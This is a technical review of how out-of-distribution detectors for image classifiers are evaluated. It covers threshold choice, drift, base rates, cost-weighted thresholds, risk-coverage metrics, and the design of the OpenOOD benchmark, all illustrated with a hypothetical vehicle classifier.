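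In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) tested whether an arc-welding model trained on overlap joints could recognise data from T-joints as unfamiliar. The model uses current and voltage signals to judge whether a weld is satisfactory. To set the threshold, they divided the model's predictions on the overlap-joint validation data into correct and incorrect ones, then chose the score that maximised Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

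This method uses data that a team already has, but it assumes that outliers score like the classifier's mistakes. The snowplough that the hypothetical classifier labelled a box lorry with 96% confidence wouldn't fit that assumption. Many mistakes involve images that fall between two known classes, such as a van that looks like a small bus, whereas an outlier can closely resemble one known class. There may also be few mistakes to work with, since a classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 50 in 1,000 images. The method therefore seems better suited to choosing a provisional threshold than to estimating how many outliers the detector will miss.

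### When scores drift

The 5% guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. On a hot afternoon or through a dirty lens, known vehicles may look slightly less like the training images. This raises their scores while the threshold stays fixed, so more than 5% of them may exceed it.

With detector A's threshold of 1.645, false alarms increase from 5% to about 13% if the known scores rise by half a standard deviation, and to 26% if they rise by a full one. The effect on misses depends on whether the outliers' scores also rise, and the table assumes they rise by the same amount.

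| Change in all scores (standard deviations of known scores) | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 81% | 0.81 |
| 0 | 5% | 65% | 0.81 |
| +0.5 | 13% | 45% | 0.81 |
| +1 | 26% | 27% | 0.81 |

AUROC is the same in every row, so remeasuring it under the new conditions would not reveal that the threshold had become wrong. Downward drift is probably more dangerous than upward drift, because the operator sees fewer false alarms and may think the system has improved, even though the miss rate has risen from 65% to 81%.

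Setting the threshold again on new known images restores the original error rates if all scores have shifted by the same amount, but not if only the known images' scores have risen. If those rise by one standard deviation while the outliers' scores don't change, restoring 5% false alarms requires a threshold of 2.645, at which detector A misses 92% of outliers. Its AUROC falls to 0.57, so no threshold separates the two groups well.

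To be a fair sample, the new calibration images must also include images that the detector rejected, with a person checking which of them show known vehicles. Recent accepted images are convenient because most of them show known vehicles, but they leave out the highest-scoring known vehicles, which the detector rejected. If the old threshold accepted 95% of known vehicles and the team sets a new one that accepts 95% of those, only about 90% of all known vehicles will pass. Repeating the procedure lowers the threshold further each time.

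### Base rates and the value of an alarm

Even when both error rates are stable, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) varies with the base rate, the proportion of outliers among all inputs. For example, if a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40% processes 10,000 images, its precision depends on how many of those images are outliers.

| | 1% outliers | 20% outliers |
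|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Outliers | 100 | 2,000 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Outliers rejected | 60 | 1,200 |
| All alarms | 555 | 1,600 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 11% | 75% |
| Outliers accepted | 40 | 800 |
| All accepted inputs | 9,445 | 8,400 |
| Share of accepted inputs that are outliers | 0.4% | 9.5% |

With 1% outliers, about eight out of nine alarms are false, and a person who checks them may soon stop taking them seriously, but nearly all the accepted images are known vehicles. With 20% outliers, most alarms are correct, but nearly one accepted image in ten is an outlier, which the classifier labels as a known vehicle.

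Odds make it easy to repeat this calculation for other base rates. An alarm multiplies the odds that an image shows an outlier by

$$\frac{1 - \text{miss rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.60}{0.05} = 12$$

At a base rate of 1%, the odds that an input is an outlier start at 1 to 99, and an alarm raises them to 12 to 99, or a probability of 11%. For half of the alarms to be right, the odds must start at 1 to 12, so about 8% of inputs must be outliers. If the base rate stayed at 1% and the detector still caught 60% of outliers, the team could reach the same result by cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.6%. Raising the threshold would normally increase misses too, so in practice the false-alarm rate would have to fall further.

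Accepting an image multiplies the odds that it is an outlier by the miss rate divided by the share of known inputs accepted, which is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Acceptance by this detector is therefore only weak evidence that an image shows a known vehicle. In the 1% column, few accepted images are outliers mainly because outliers are rare to begin with.

A change in the base rate of outliers can affect the rejection rate in the same way as drift. With 1% outliers, the detector rejects 5.55% of all images. If the rejection rate rises to 13%, the scores of known images may have drifted upwards by half a standard deviation, or outliers may now make up around 15% of the traffic. Drift calls for a new threshold, while more outliers mean that the alarms deserve more attention than before. The team can tell which has happened by labelling a random sample of the rejected images.

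### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

There is nothing special about 5% false alarms. An operator who can estimate the base rate $\pi$ and the costs of the two errors can choose a threshold directly. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss, $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm, $m(t)$ the miss rate at threshold $t$ and $a(t)$ the false-alarm rate. The expected cost per input is

$$C(t) = \pi\,c_m\,m(t) + (1-\pi)\,c_f\,a(t)$$

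The operator calculates this for each candidate threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest value. The calculation should use error rates rather than error counts from the validation set, because that set rarely has the same proportion of outliers as the road.

A simpler version shows whether a detector is worth running at all. In the 1% column of the base-rate table, the detector prevents 60 misses but causes 495 false alarms, so it is worth running if a miss is more than 8.25 times as bad as a false alarm. In the 20% column, it prevents 1,200 misses and causes 400 false alarms, so a miss only needs to be more than a third as bad. Rejecting every input in the 20% column would prevent the other 800 misses but add 7,600 false alarms, which is better than running the detector if a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

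Detectors A and B show how much the choice of threshold can matter. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives weighted error totals for 10,000 inputs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Base rate | Detector | Cost at 5% false alarms | Lowest cost | Error rates at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 1,790 | 1,760 | 3% false alarms, 74% misses |
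| 1% | B | 1,350 | 1,220 | 2% false alarms, 53% misses |
| 20% | A | 26,320 | 7,050 | 74% false alarms, 3% misses |
| 20% | B | 17,580 | 8,000 | rejects everything |

At a base rate of 1%, the usual threshold is close to the best one for both detectors, and B is clearly cheaper. At 20%, the usual threshold is a very expensive mistake. Detector A becomes the better choice, though only just worth running, since sending every image to a person would cost 8,000. B is no use there, because no threshold beats rejecting everything. (With one image in five an outlier and misses this costly, the operator would probably do better to add the commonest outliers to the classifier's training classes.)

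The reversal happens for the same reason as the one between the two versions of FPR95. A high threshold is better when outliers are rare, and at that threshold B catches more of them than A. If outliers are common and missing one is a serious error, a low threshold is better, but B still misses the outliers it gives low scores.

Threshold rules that ignore costs still imply a cost ratio. Maximising Youden's J is the same as minimising the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. On real outliers, this minimises expected cost only if $\pi c_m = (1-\pi)c_f$, where $\pi$ is the base rate of outliers and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. A miss would have to cost 99 times as much as a false alarm at a base rate of 1%, but only 4 times as much at 20%. DeVries and Taylor's detection error implies the same ratios.

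Operators seldom know $\pi$, $c_m$ and $c_f$ precisely. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of $\pi c_m$ to $(1-\pi)c_f$, so they can try a few plausible values of that ratio and see how far the threshold moves. The miss rates are harder to obtain, because they have to be measured on outliers like those on the road.

### AUTC and the scale of the scores

An operator who can't place the threshold exactly might prefer a detector whose errors change little when the threshold moves. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC), where lower is better, is an attempt to measure this. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

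$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 a(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 m(t)\,dt\right)$$

The formula turns out to be simpler than it looks. A known image with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the false-alarm area before averaging. That area is therefore the mean score of the known images, $\bar{s}_k$. In the same way, the miss area is one minus the mean score of the outliers, $\bar{s}_o$. This gives

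$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}_o - \bar{s}_k)}{2}$$

AUTC depends only on the gap between the average score of known images and the average score of outliers. It is 0 if every known image scores 0 and every outlier scores 1, and 0.5 if the two averages are equal. If every known image scores 0.50 and every outlier scores 0.51, AUTC is 0.495, even though every outlier scores higher than every known image.

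In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, ODIN had the better AUROC and SNGP the better AUTC. The AUTC values correspond to gaps of 0.33 for ODIN and 0.47 for SNGP. The larger gap would be a good reason to prefer SNGP if a score difference of 0.1 meant the same for both detectors, but nothing guarantees this.

Liang and colleagues set ODIN's temperature to 1,000 in one of their main examples. Dividing logits by 1,000 makes them nearly equal, so in a ten-class system every softmax probability comes out close to 0.1. If the outlier score is one minus the top probability, the snowplough, with logits of 6, 2 and eight zeros, scores 0.8995. A clear image of a bus, with a logit of 12 for bus and 0 for everything else, scores 0.8989. The snowplough correctly scores higher, but the AUTC for the pair is 0.4997. At that temperature, a ten-class ODIN detector will have an AUTC of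 almost exactly 0.5 however well it ranks the images, unless the evaluator rescales its scores first.

Rescaling the scores can also distort the AUTC. A common method subtracts the lowest score in the test and divides by the range, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. With this method, the nine-image test has an AUTC of 0.30. If the top outlier's score again rises from 9 to 900, the rescaling squeezes the other eight scores into the bottom hundredth of the range, and the AUTC rises to 0.37. A higher AUTC is supposed to mean a worse detector, but this detector has become no worse at any threshold.

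AUTC is therefore most informative when the scores share a meaningful scale, such as when both detectors produce well-calibrated probabilities of being an outlier. For other scores, an evaluator can move the threshold up and down by half a standard deviation of the known scores and report the false-alarm and miss rates at each setting. Stretching the scale doesn't change these rates, and an operator can use them directly in the cost formula.

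## Which inputs a detector should be expected to reject

To count a detector's misses, we must first decide which inputs it should have rejected. Researchers have variously designed detectors to reject only new classes, anything that departs from the training data, or anything the classifier gets wrong. Three hypothetical images from the vehicle system show how these aims differ: a bus in fog, a snowplough in clear air, and a bus in clear air that the classifier labels a van.

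### Three targets

Zhang et al. and Lu et al. follow the usual convention that a detector should reject only new classes, so the vehicle system should reject the snowplough and accept both buses. Zhang et al. argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. They add that a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when the detector rejects an input, so if it rejects blurry dogs, any ability the classifier has to recognise them goes unused.

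A detector may be expected to reject **any departure from the training data**. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) defines the task as deciding whether a sample belongs to the distribution of the training inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise defines detection as identifying inputs that deviate significantly from that distribution. If the training images contain no fog, the foggy bus is an outlier under this definition, while the bus labelled a van is an ordinary input. This target makes sense for a system approved to run only in the conditions where it was tested.

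It is hard to decide how much an input must differ from the training data before a detector should reject it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) list earlier studies that used added noise, altered brightness, simulated rain or real snow as outliers. They then brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. At 80%, the network still classifies four in five photographs correctly, so it is debatable whether those photographs are outliers. Any cut-off is subjective, and Guérin and colleagues note that even ordinary test images differ enough from the training images to require some extrapolation.

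A detector can be expected to reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues prefer this target and call it "out-of-model-scope" detection. If a classifier has ten classes and none of them is "snowplough", the detector should reject a snowplough because no available label is right. It should also reject a bus that the classifier labels a van, but it should reject a bus in fog only if the classifier mislabels it. Anyone with labelled images can check this target without deciding whether fog makes an image out-of-distribution. However, the target is specific to one network, so retraining the classifier changes which inputs the detector should reject.

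| Target | Bus in fog | Snowplough in clear air | Bus labelled a van |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | accept | reject | accept |
| Any departure from the training data | reject | reject | accept |
| Classifier errors | reject if mislabelled | reject | reject |

The term "out-of-model-scope" has since acquired a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features its predictions are known to depend on. By that standard, a detector should reject such an input even if the prediction happens to be correct.

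### The full-spectrum test

In a standard benchmark, the known test images come from the same collection as the training images, so they don't show known classes in unfamiliar weather, such as a bus in fog. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar classes and one that reacts to unfamiliar weather can therefore score the same. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues ran a test they call full-spectrum, which adds altered images of known classes to the known test images and leaves the outliers unchanged.

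For ImageNet, the additions come from three collections. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 images from it. ImageNet-R contains known classes in other styles, such as cartoons and sketches. ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of photographs of the original classes. The table gives AUROC on near-OOD outliers for four detectors on a ResNet-50 network.

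| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 15.2 |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 12.6 |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 10.3 |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 6.7 |

SHE uses stored features from the training images, GradNorm uses the gradients of the network's loss, and MOS retrains the network with its classes sorted into groups. The full-spectrum test exactly reverses the order of the four detectors. Most of the other detectors also lost more than ten points. Some detectors dropped less on far-OOD outliers. GradNorm fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, while MSP fell from 85.2% to 72.3%. The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining SHE with AugMix, a training-time data augmentation method.

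Zhang and colleagues take these falls as a sign that detectors are too sensitive to harmless changes in appearance. This interpretation is only partly convincing, because many of the changes were not harmless. The classifier's accuracy on the known images dropped from 76% to 54%, so it mislabelled nearly half of the images that the detector was supposed to accept. MSP tends to flag mislabelled images because their top probability is often low. Some of its 15-point fall may therefore come from flagging images that an operator would have wanted to reject. Splitting the altered images by whether the classifier labelled them correctly would show how much of the fall this explains.

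### Equal errors, unequal metrics

A small example shows how much the targets can differ. Suppose a test set has 72 known images that the classifier labels correctly, 8 that it mislabels, and 20 outliers. Detector C rejects all 20 outliers and nothing else. Detector D rejects 12 of the outliers and all 8 mislabelled images.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 80 | 80 |
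| Wrong labels among them | 8 | 8 |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 40% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With either detector, 8 of the 80 labels that a user relies on would be wrong. The outlier metrics still rate C as perfect and D as mediocre, because they count the rejection of a mislabelled bus as a false alarm. A detector that rejected all 28 problem images would leave no wrong labels, yet its AUROC would be 0.95, which is below C's. (The AUROC here treats "accept" and "reject" as the only two scores.)

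Guérin and colleagues looked for this problem by running six detectors on two networks, using 27 outlier sets made from new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks on the classifier. They found that very good results on outliers can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the detector that is best at catching errors. They also found that a detector worked better when it was fitted without the training images that the classifier mislabels.

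### Risk-coverage curves

To score a detector against classifier errors, an evaluator can plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts. The selective risk, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it, is the average loss on accepted inputs. If every wrong label counts as a loss of 1, that becomes

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted inputs with a wrong label}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}$$

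Selective risk here counts accepted outliers as wrong labels. Detectors C and D both have 80% coverage and 10% selective risk. Without a detector, coverage would be 100% and selective risk would be 28%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Suppose ten images are ranked by detector score, lowest first, and the fifth and sixth have wrong labels. The risk is 0 while the detector accepts up to four images, then 1/5, 2/6, 2/7, 2/8, 2/9 and 2/10 as it accepts more. The AURC is the average of the ten values, 0.149.

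AURC depends on the classifier as well as the detector. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, count this as its main advantage. The obvious alternative, failure AUROC, is the probability that a misclassified input has a higher outlier score than a correctly classified one. A detector that requires retraining the classifier can improve its failure AUROC by making the classifier less accurate, as long as the new mistakes are easy to detect.

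ConfidNet, a detector that learns to estimate the probability of the correct class, had a better failure AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than softmax confidence averaged over runs with dropout, which switches off random units in the network. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version had the better AURC, with 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

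### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues point out that research on outliers, misclassification, selective prediction and uncertainty usually shares the stated goal of catching a classifier's failures. Each field has its own metrics and baselines, so methods from different fields are rarely compared. The FD-Shifts study evaluated them together.

It used six image collections, including medical images, wildlife-camera pictures and house numbers. Besides ordinary held-out images, the tests included corrupted images, new classes, and new subtypes of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training images of apes. The researchers trained convolutional networks and used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

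The detectors included MSP, the largest logit, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, several measures averaged over 50 dropout runs, ConfidNet, the confidence output of DeVries and Taylor, and DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain. The Mahalanobis detector ran only on the transformer. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues removed known-class images that the classifier got wrong, so that those tests would measure only how well a detector separates outliers from correctly classified images.

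Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best on every test without new classes, for both kinds of network. In the published results for the convolutional networks, plain softmax confidence (MSP) had a lower AURC than the largest logit on ten of the 12 tests without new classes and tied on the other two. The largest logit did better on eight of the 11 tests with new classes.

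The Mahalanobis detector followed a similar pattern on the transformer. It did worse than MSP on all 12 tests without new classes. On tests with new classes, it did better than MSP when the outliers were digits held out from the house-number collection (0.124 against 0.147), but worse when they were classes held out from the wildlife cameras (0.360 against 0.267).

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. That conclusion depends heavily on which failures are included. An operator worried mainly about snowploughs has some reason to try the largest logit first, but one worried about fog and mislabelled buses has little reason to look beyond softmax.

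They also found that when a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many top probabilities to exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank those inputs. On CIFAR-10 with the transformer, the failure AUROC was 85.9% at 32 bits and 94.9% at 64. In earlier comparisons on transformers, other methods may have beaten a softmax baseline that was weak only because of rounding.

### A correction to AURC

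In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues later found that AURC itself gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Their group includes three of the FD-Shifts researchers.

In the ten-image example, moving the two wrong labels from fifth and sixth place to first and last leaves the failure AUROC at 0.5 but doubles AURC from 0.149 to 0.303. The failure AUROC stays the same because half of the pairs of a wrong and a correct label are ranked correctly in both orders. AURC rises because the wrong label in first place makes the risk 100% when the detector accepts one image, 50% when it accepts two, and so on.

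Traub and colleagues divide by all inputs instead of by accepted inputs. Their "generalized risk" is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and mislabels, which is 8% for detectors C and D. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is 0.11 for both orders of the ten images. For a large test it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,\text{acc}\,(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

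where $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the failure AUROC and $\text{acc}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Improving either of them while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC. AURC lacks this property.

In one CIFAR-10 comparison, DeepGamblers was more accurate than a dropout detector and ranked its errors better, but the dropout detector had the better AURC. Most of DeepGamblers' penalty came from a handful of its 446 errors, which it made with high confidence. These images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly penalising DeepGamblers for faults in the data.

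In a comparison of 13 detector scores on six collections, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five collections. The AUGRC rankings are therefore safer than the original ones for choosing between close competitors in FD-Shifts. Selective risk is still the right metric when an operator has a single threshold and wants to know how often an accepted label will be wrong.

### The human-centric evaluation

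In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also propose that a detector should reject classifier errors, accepting an image only if the classifier's label matches the one a person gave it.

They compared the miss rates of MSP and GradNorm at 5% false alarms on a ResNet-50, averaged over four outlier sets. MSP was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm when all ImageNet validation images counted as known, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly labelled ones did. The mislabelled images that MSP flags use up the 5% allowance for false alarms. Removing them allows a lower threshold, so the detector catches more outliers.

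For their main test, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that either 95% or 99% of correctly labelled training images passed. New images will probably pass less often. They computed a detection error rate, the share of test images on which the detector was wrong. They ran nine detectors on 45 networks, using four test sets of new classes and four of ImageNet classes, with ordinary, corrupted, restyled and resampled images respectively.

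No detector consistently beat MSP by a significant margin, and the ranking depended on the threshold. With VGG19 and a threshold that accepted 99% of training images, MSP had an average error rate of 31.8% and ReAct 33.7%. At 95%, ReAct was slightly ahead, with 21.2% against 21.8% for MSP.

The averages need careful interpretation because four of the eight test sets contain only outliers. A detector that rejected everything would make no errors on those four, and its error rate on the other four would equal the classifier's accuracy. The published figures imply VGG19 accuracies of roughly 72%, 49%, 60% and 34% on the latter sets, so this detector's average error rate over all eight would be about 27%. That is lower than the average for any of the nine detectors at the 99% setting, though not lower than the best ones at 95%. The detection error rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of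 test images, and the 99% results may reflect the lenient threshold more than the quality of the detectors. FD-Shifts is better evidence for softmax confidence because it doesn't rely on one threshold.

### What a combined score can hide

A score that treats every error alike doesn't show the system's maintainers which repair to make. The system needs an extra class to handle snowploughs, but more bus images or a clean lens if it fails on buses that are hard to recognise.

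*Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) describes a classifier that computes a separate probability for outliers, $p_{\text{OOD}}$, alongside the probabilities $p_i$ of the known classes. If the outlier probability is the largest, the system rejects the input as an outlier. If a known class leads but falls below a threshold, the system rejects the input as ambiguous. To compute AUROC for both faults together, the method merges the two into

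$$\min\{\,1 - p_{\text{OOD}},\; \max_i p_i + \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small adjustment and a low value means rejection. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. A snowplough with an outlier probability of 0.5 and a box-lorry probability of 0.45 gets min(0.5, 0.55), or 0.5. A blurred bus with an outlier probability of 0.1, 0.4 for bus and 0.38 for van gets min(0.9, 0.5), which is also 0.5. The merged scores are identical, and only the separate probabilities reveal which fault occurred.

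Theory also supports keeping both quantities. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) formalizes the problem in several ways and proves that all the versions share the same class of best strategies. Each strategy has to trade off catching misclassified inputs against catching outliers. Most detectors produce a single uncertainty score, so an operator cannot adjust that balance.

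Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by reporting three rates instead of two: the share of outliers accepted, the share of mislabelled known inputs accepted, and the share of correctly labelled inputs rejected. These are 0%, 100% and 0% for detector C, and 40%, 0% and 0% for detector D. An operator can then weight each type of error by its severity. If labelling a snowplough as a lorry is five times as bad as labelling a bus as a van, the 8 errors that D accepts are as bad as 40 of C's.

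## How OpenOOD chooses its outliers, and how the choice moves the scores

A detector's AUROC and miss rate depend on the outliers in the test, and research groups have often picked their own. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to replace these choices with a common suite of benchmarks. They noted that some papers reported results only on datasets where the proposed method did well, and that scores on some tests already exceeded 99%, leaving little to improve. Their first version covered 35 methods and nine benchmarks in a shared codebase.

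Four of the nine benchmarks tested out-of-distribution detection. Their known datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues dropped MNIST as a known dataset and added ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that requires less computation.

Version 1.5 of OpenOOD came out in June 2023 together with a public leaderboard site, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). The site has six leaderboards, one for each of the four known datasets and two for the full-spectrum tests on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in October 2024. They plan a version 2 of OpenOOD that goes beyond image classification, but as of January 2026 the site had not announced its release, and the only news item there was the 2023 launch.

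### The sets and the rules

| Known dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 597 ImageNet classes |
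| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O | none |

SVHN contains house numbers, Places365 has scenes, and iNaturalist has plants and animals. SSB-hard covers 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet.

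Zhang and colleagues tune each post-hoc detector on validation images and keep the setting with the best AUROC. The validation outliers are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O photographs for ImageNet, none of which appear in the tests. They also use the same validation images to choose which checkpoint to keep from a network's training.

This is far better than tuning on the test outliers, but the validation outliers still come from the same collections as some of the test sets. A setting that suits Tiny ImageNet photographs probably has an advantage on the Tiny ImageNet test. Some detectors also use the validation data to fit more than one or two settings. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that sorts the classes by logit and checks whether they come in the usual order for the predicted class. It learns a weight for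 each position in that order, up to 20 in all, by regression on validation data to separate known images from outliers. The paper still lists the detector among those trained without outliers.

**Training outliers.** Some methods train the network on outliers as well as on normal data. The best known is Outlier Exposure (OE), which trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier. In version 1, the training outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, although Tiny ImageNet was also a test set. A network could therefore learn to recognise the same classes that were used to test it on unfamiliar images. In version 1.5, no class appears in more than one of the training, validation and test outlier sets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes.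 They provide no training outliers for the full ImageNet, because images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

Yang and colleagues ran every method once, which they call a weakness of their results. OpenOOD version 1.5 trains each network three times, except on the full ImageNet. Scores can vary widely between runs. For example, OpenGAN, a detector that learns from artificially generated features, averaged 54.6% AUROC on CIFAR-10's far group with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so a single run could have made it look useful or worse than chance.

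### Borrowed datasets

Most of the CIFAR outliers come from datasets that other researchers built for different purposes: MNIST and SVHN for reading digits, Places365 for recognising scenes, and Textures for describing surfaces. Reusing them saves a great deal of work because the images are already labelled and other papers have used them. However, their availability is no evidence that a classifier of colour photographs will often receive a white digit on a black background. Similarly, the vehicle team could test its detector on existing chest X-rays and sonar images, but the results would reveal little about how it handles snowploughs.

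OpenOOD doesn't choose its outliers for convenience alone. Each near group includes a set from the same source as the known images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't easily separate them by picture style. For ImageNet, OpenOOD also includes sets built to test outlier detection. Researchers picked the images in one of these sets, NINCO, by hand because earlier outlier sets contained too many errors.

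### Near and far

In version 1, a near set differed from the known images only in its classes, and a far set also differed clearly in style. Version 1.5 roughly keeps this rule for CIFAR. Tiny ImageNet, a near set, shows specific objects as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, patterns and scenery.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found the rule hard to apply, because almost anything resembles one of its 1,000 varied classes. Instead, they labeled the sets on which existing detectors did poorly as near and those on which detectors did well as far. A set's label can therefore change even if its images don't. Yang and colleagues had included neither iNaturalist nor OpenImage-O in ImageNet's far group, but both are in it in version 1.5.

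The CIFAR-100 results help check whether outliers that look more different are easier to detect, because the division into near and far groups doesn't depend on detector scores. MSP did worse on the far group, with an average AUROC of 77.8%, compared with 80.3% on the near group. Nine of the 20 post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested also did worse on the far group. Of all six sets, MSP did best on Tiny ImageNet, which is near, and worst on MNIST, which is far.

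A reversal like this is unlikely on ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues used detectors' results to group the outlier sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. They report that near-OOD detection remains the harder problem on ImageNet, but this follows largely from that grouping.

Past research may also have influenced which sets count as easy. On the full ImageNet, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points on the far group (95.7% against 85.2%) but by only 2.2 points on the near group (78.2% against 76.0%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets. If so, some sets may count as "far" partly because researchers have worked on them more, and some of today's near sets could become far after a few years of similar work.

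### What an average over sets means

The average AUROC over the sets in a group has an exact interpretation, because AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs. If a share $w_i$ of all outliers comes from set $i$, the AUROC for the whole mixture is

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{AUROC}_i$$

The equally weighted average for CIFAR-100's far group is the AUROC on outliers drawn in equal parts from handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Any other mixture would be just as legitimate and could change the detectors' ranking.

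Denipitiyage and colleagues report results for each set separately. The table below gives AUROC for five post-hoc detectors, and the last two columns show how the average changes when one set is left out.

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | All four | Without MNIST | Without Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 98.2% | 53.8% | 69.8% | 42.3% | 66.0% | 55.3% | 73.9% |
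| MSP | 76.1% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| RMDS | 79.7% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| KNN | 82.4% | 84.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| VIM | 81.9% | 83.1% | 85.9% | 75.9% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 83.6% |

MDSEns is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from several layers of the network. It is nearly perfect on MNIST, little better than chance on house numbers and worse than chance on scenes. One likely reason is that the early layers respond to simple features such as edges and brightness, which clearly distinguish a white digit on black from a colour photograph but don't help much in telling one colour photograph from another.

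With all four sets, MSP leads MDSEns by about 12 points, and without MNIST the lead grows to 23. Giving MNIST more weight has the opposite effect, and MDSEns overtakes MSP once MNIST has just over 51% of the weight. An evaluator could also get there with equal weights by adding three more sets on which the two detectors score as they do on MNIST. MDSEns would then average 79.8% and MSP 77.0%, although neither detector had changed. (Version 1 did include one set of this general kind, FashionMNIST, whose pictures of clothes have a similar background to MNIST's digits.)

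MDSEns scores too low on CIFAR-100 to be a likely choice, but the order also changes among the best detectors. RMDS, which corrects the Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an image is relative to the training set as a whole, has the highest average over the four sets. Without Places365, the highest average belongs to VIM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features depart from the usual pattern. The gaps among RMDS, KNN and VIM are small, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.2 to 0.6 points, so neither ranking is very reliable.

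An operator who knows roughly which outliers to expect can choose the weights accordingly. In the earlier example of two vehicle detectors, the one with the higher average was much worse on snowploughs. If farm animals and household objects are equally common, the other detector does better overall when snowploughs make up more than 40% of the outliers.

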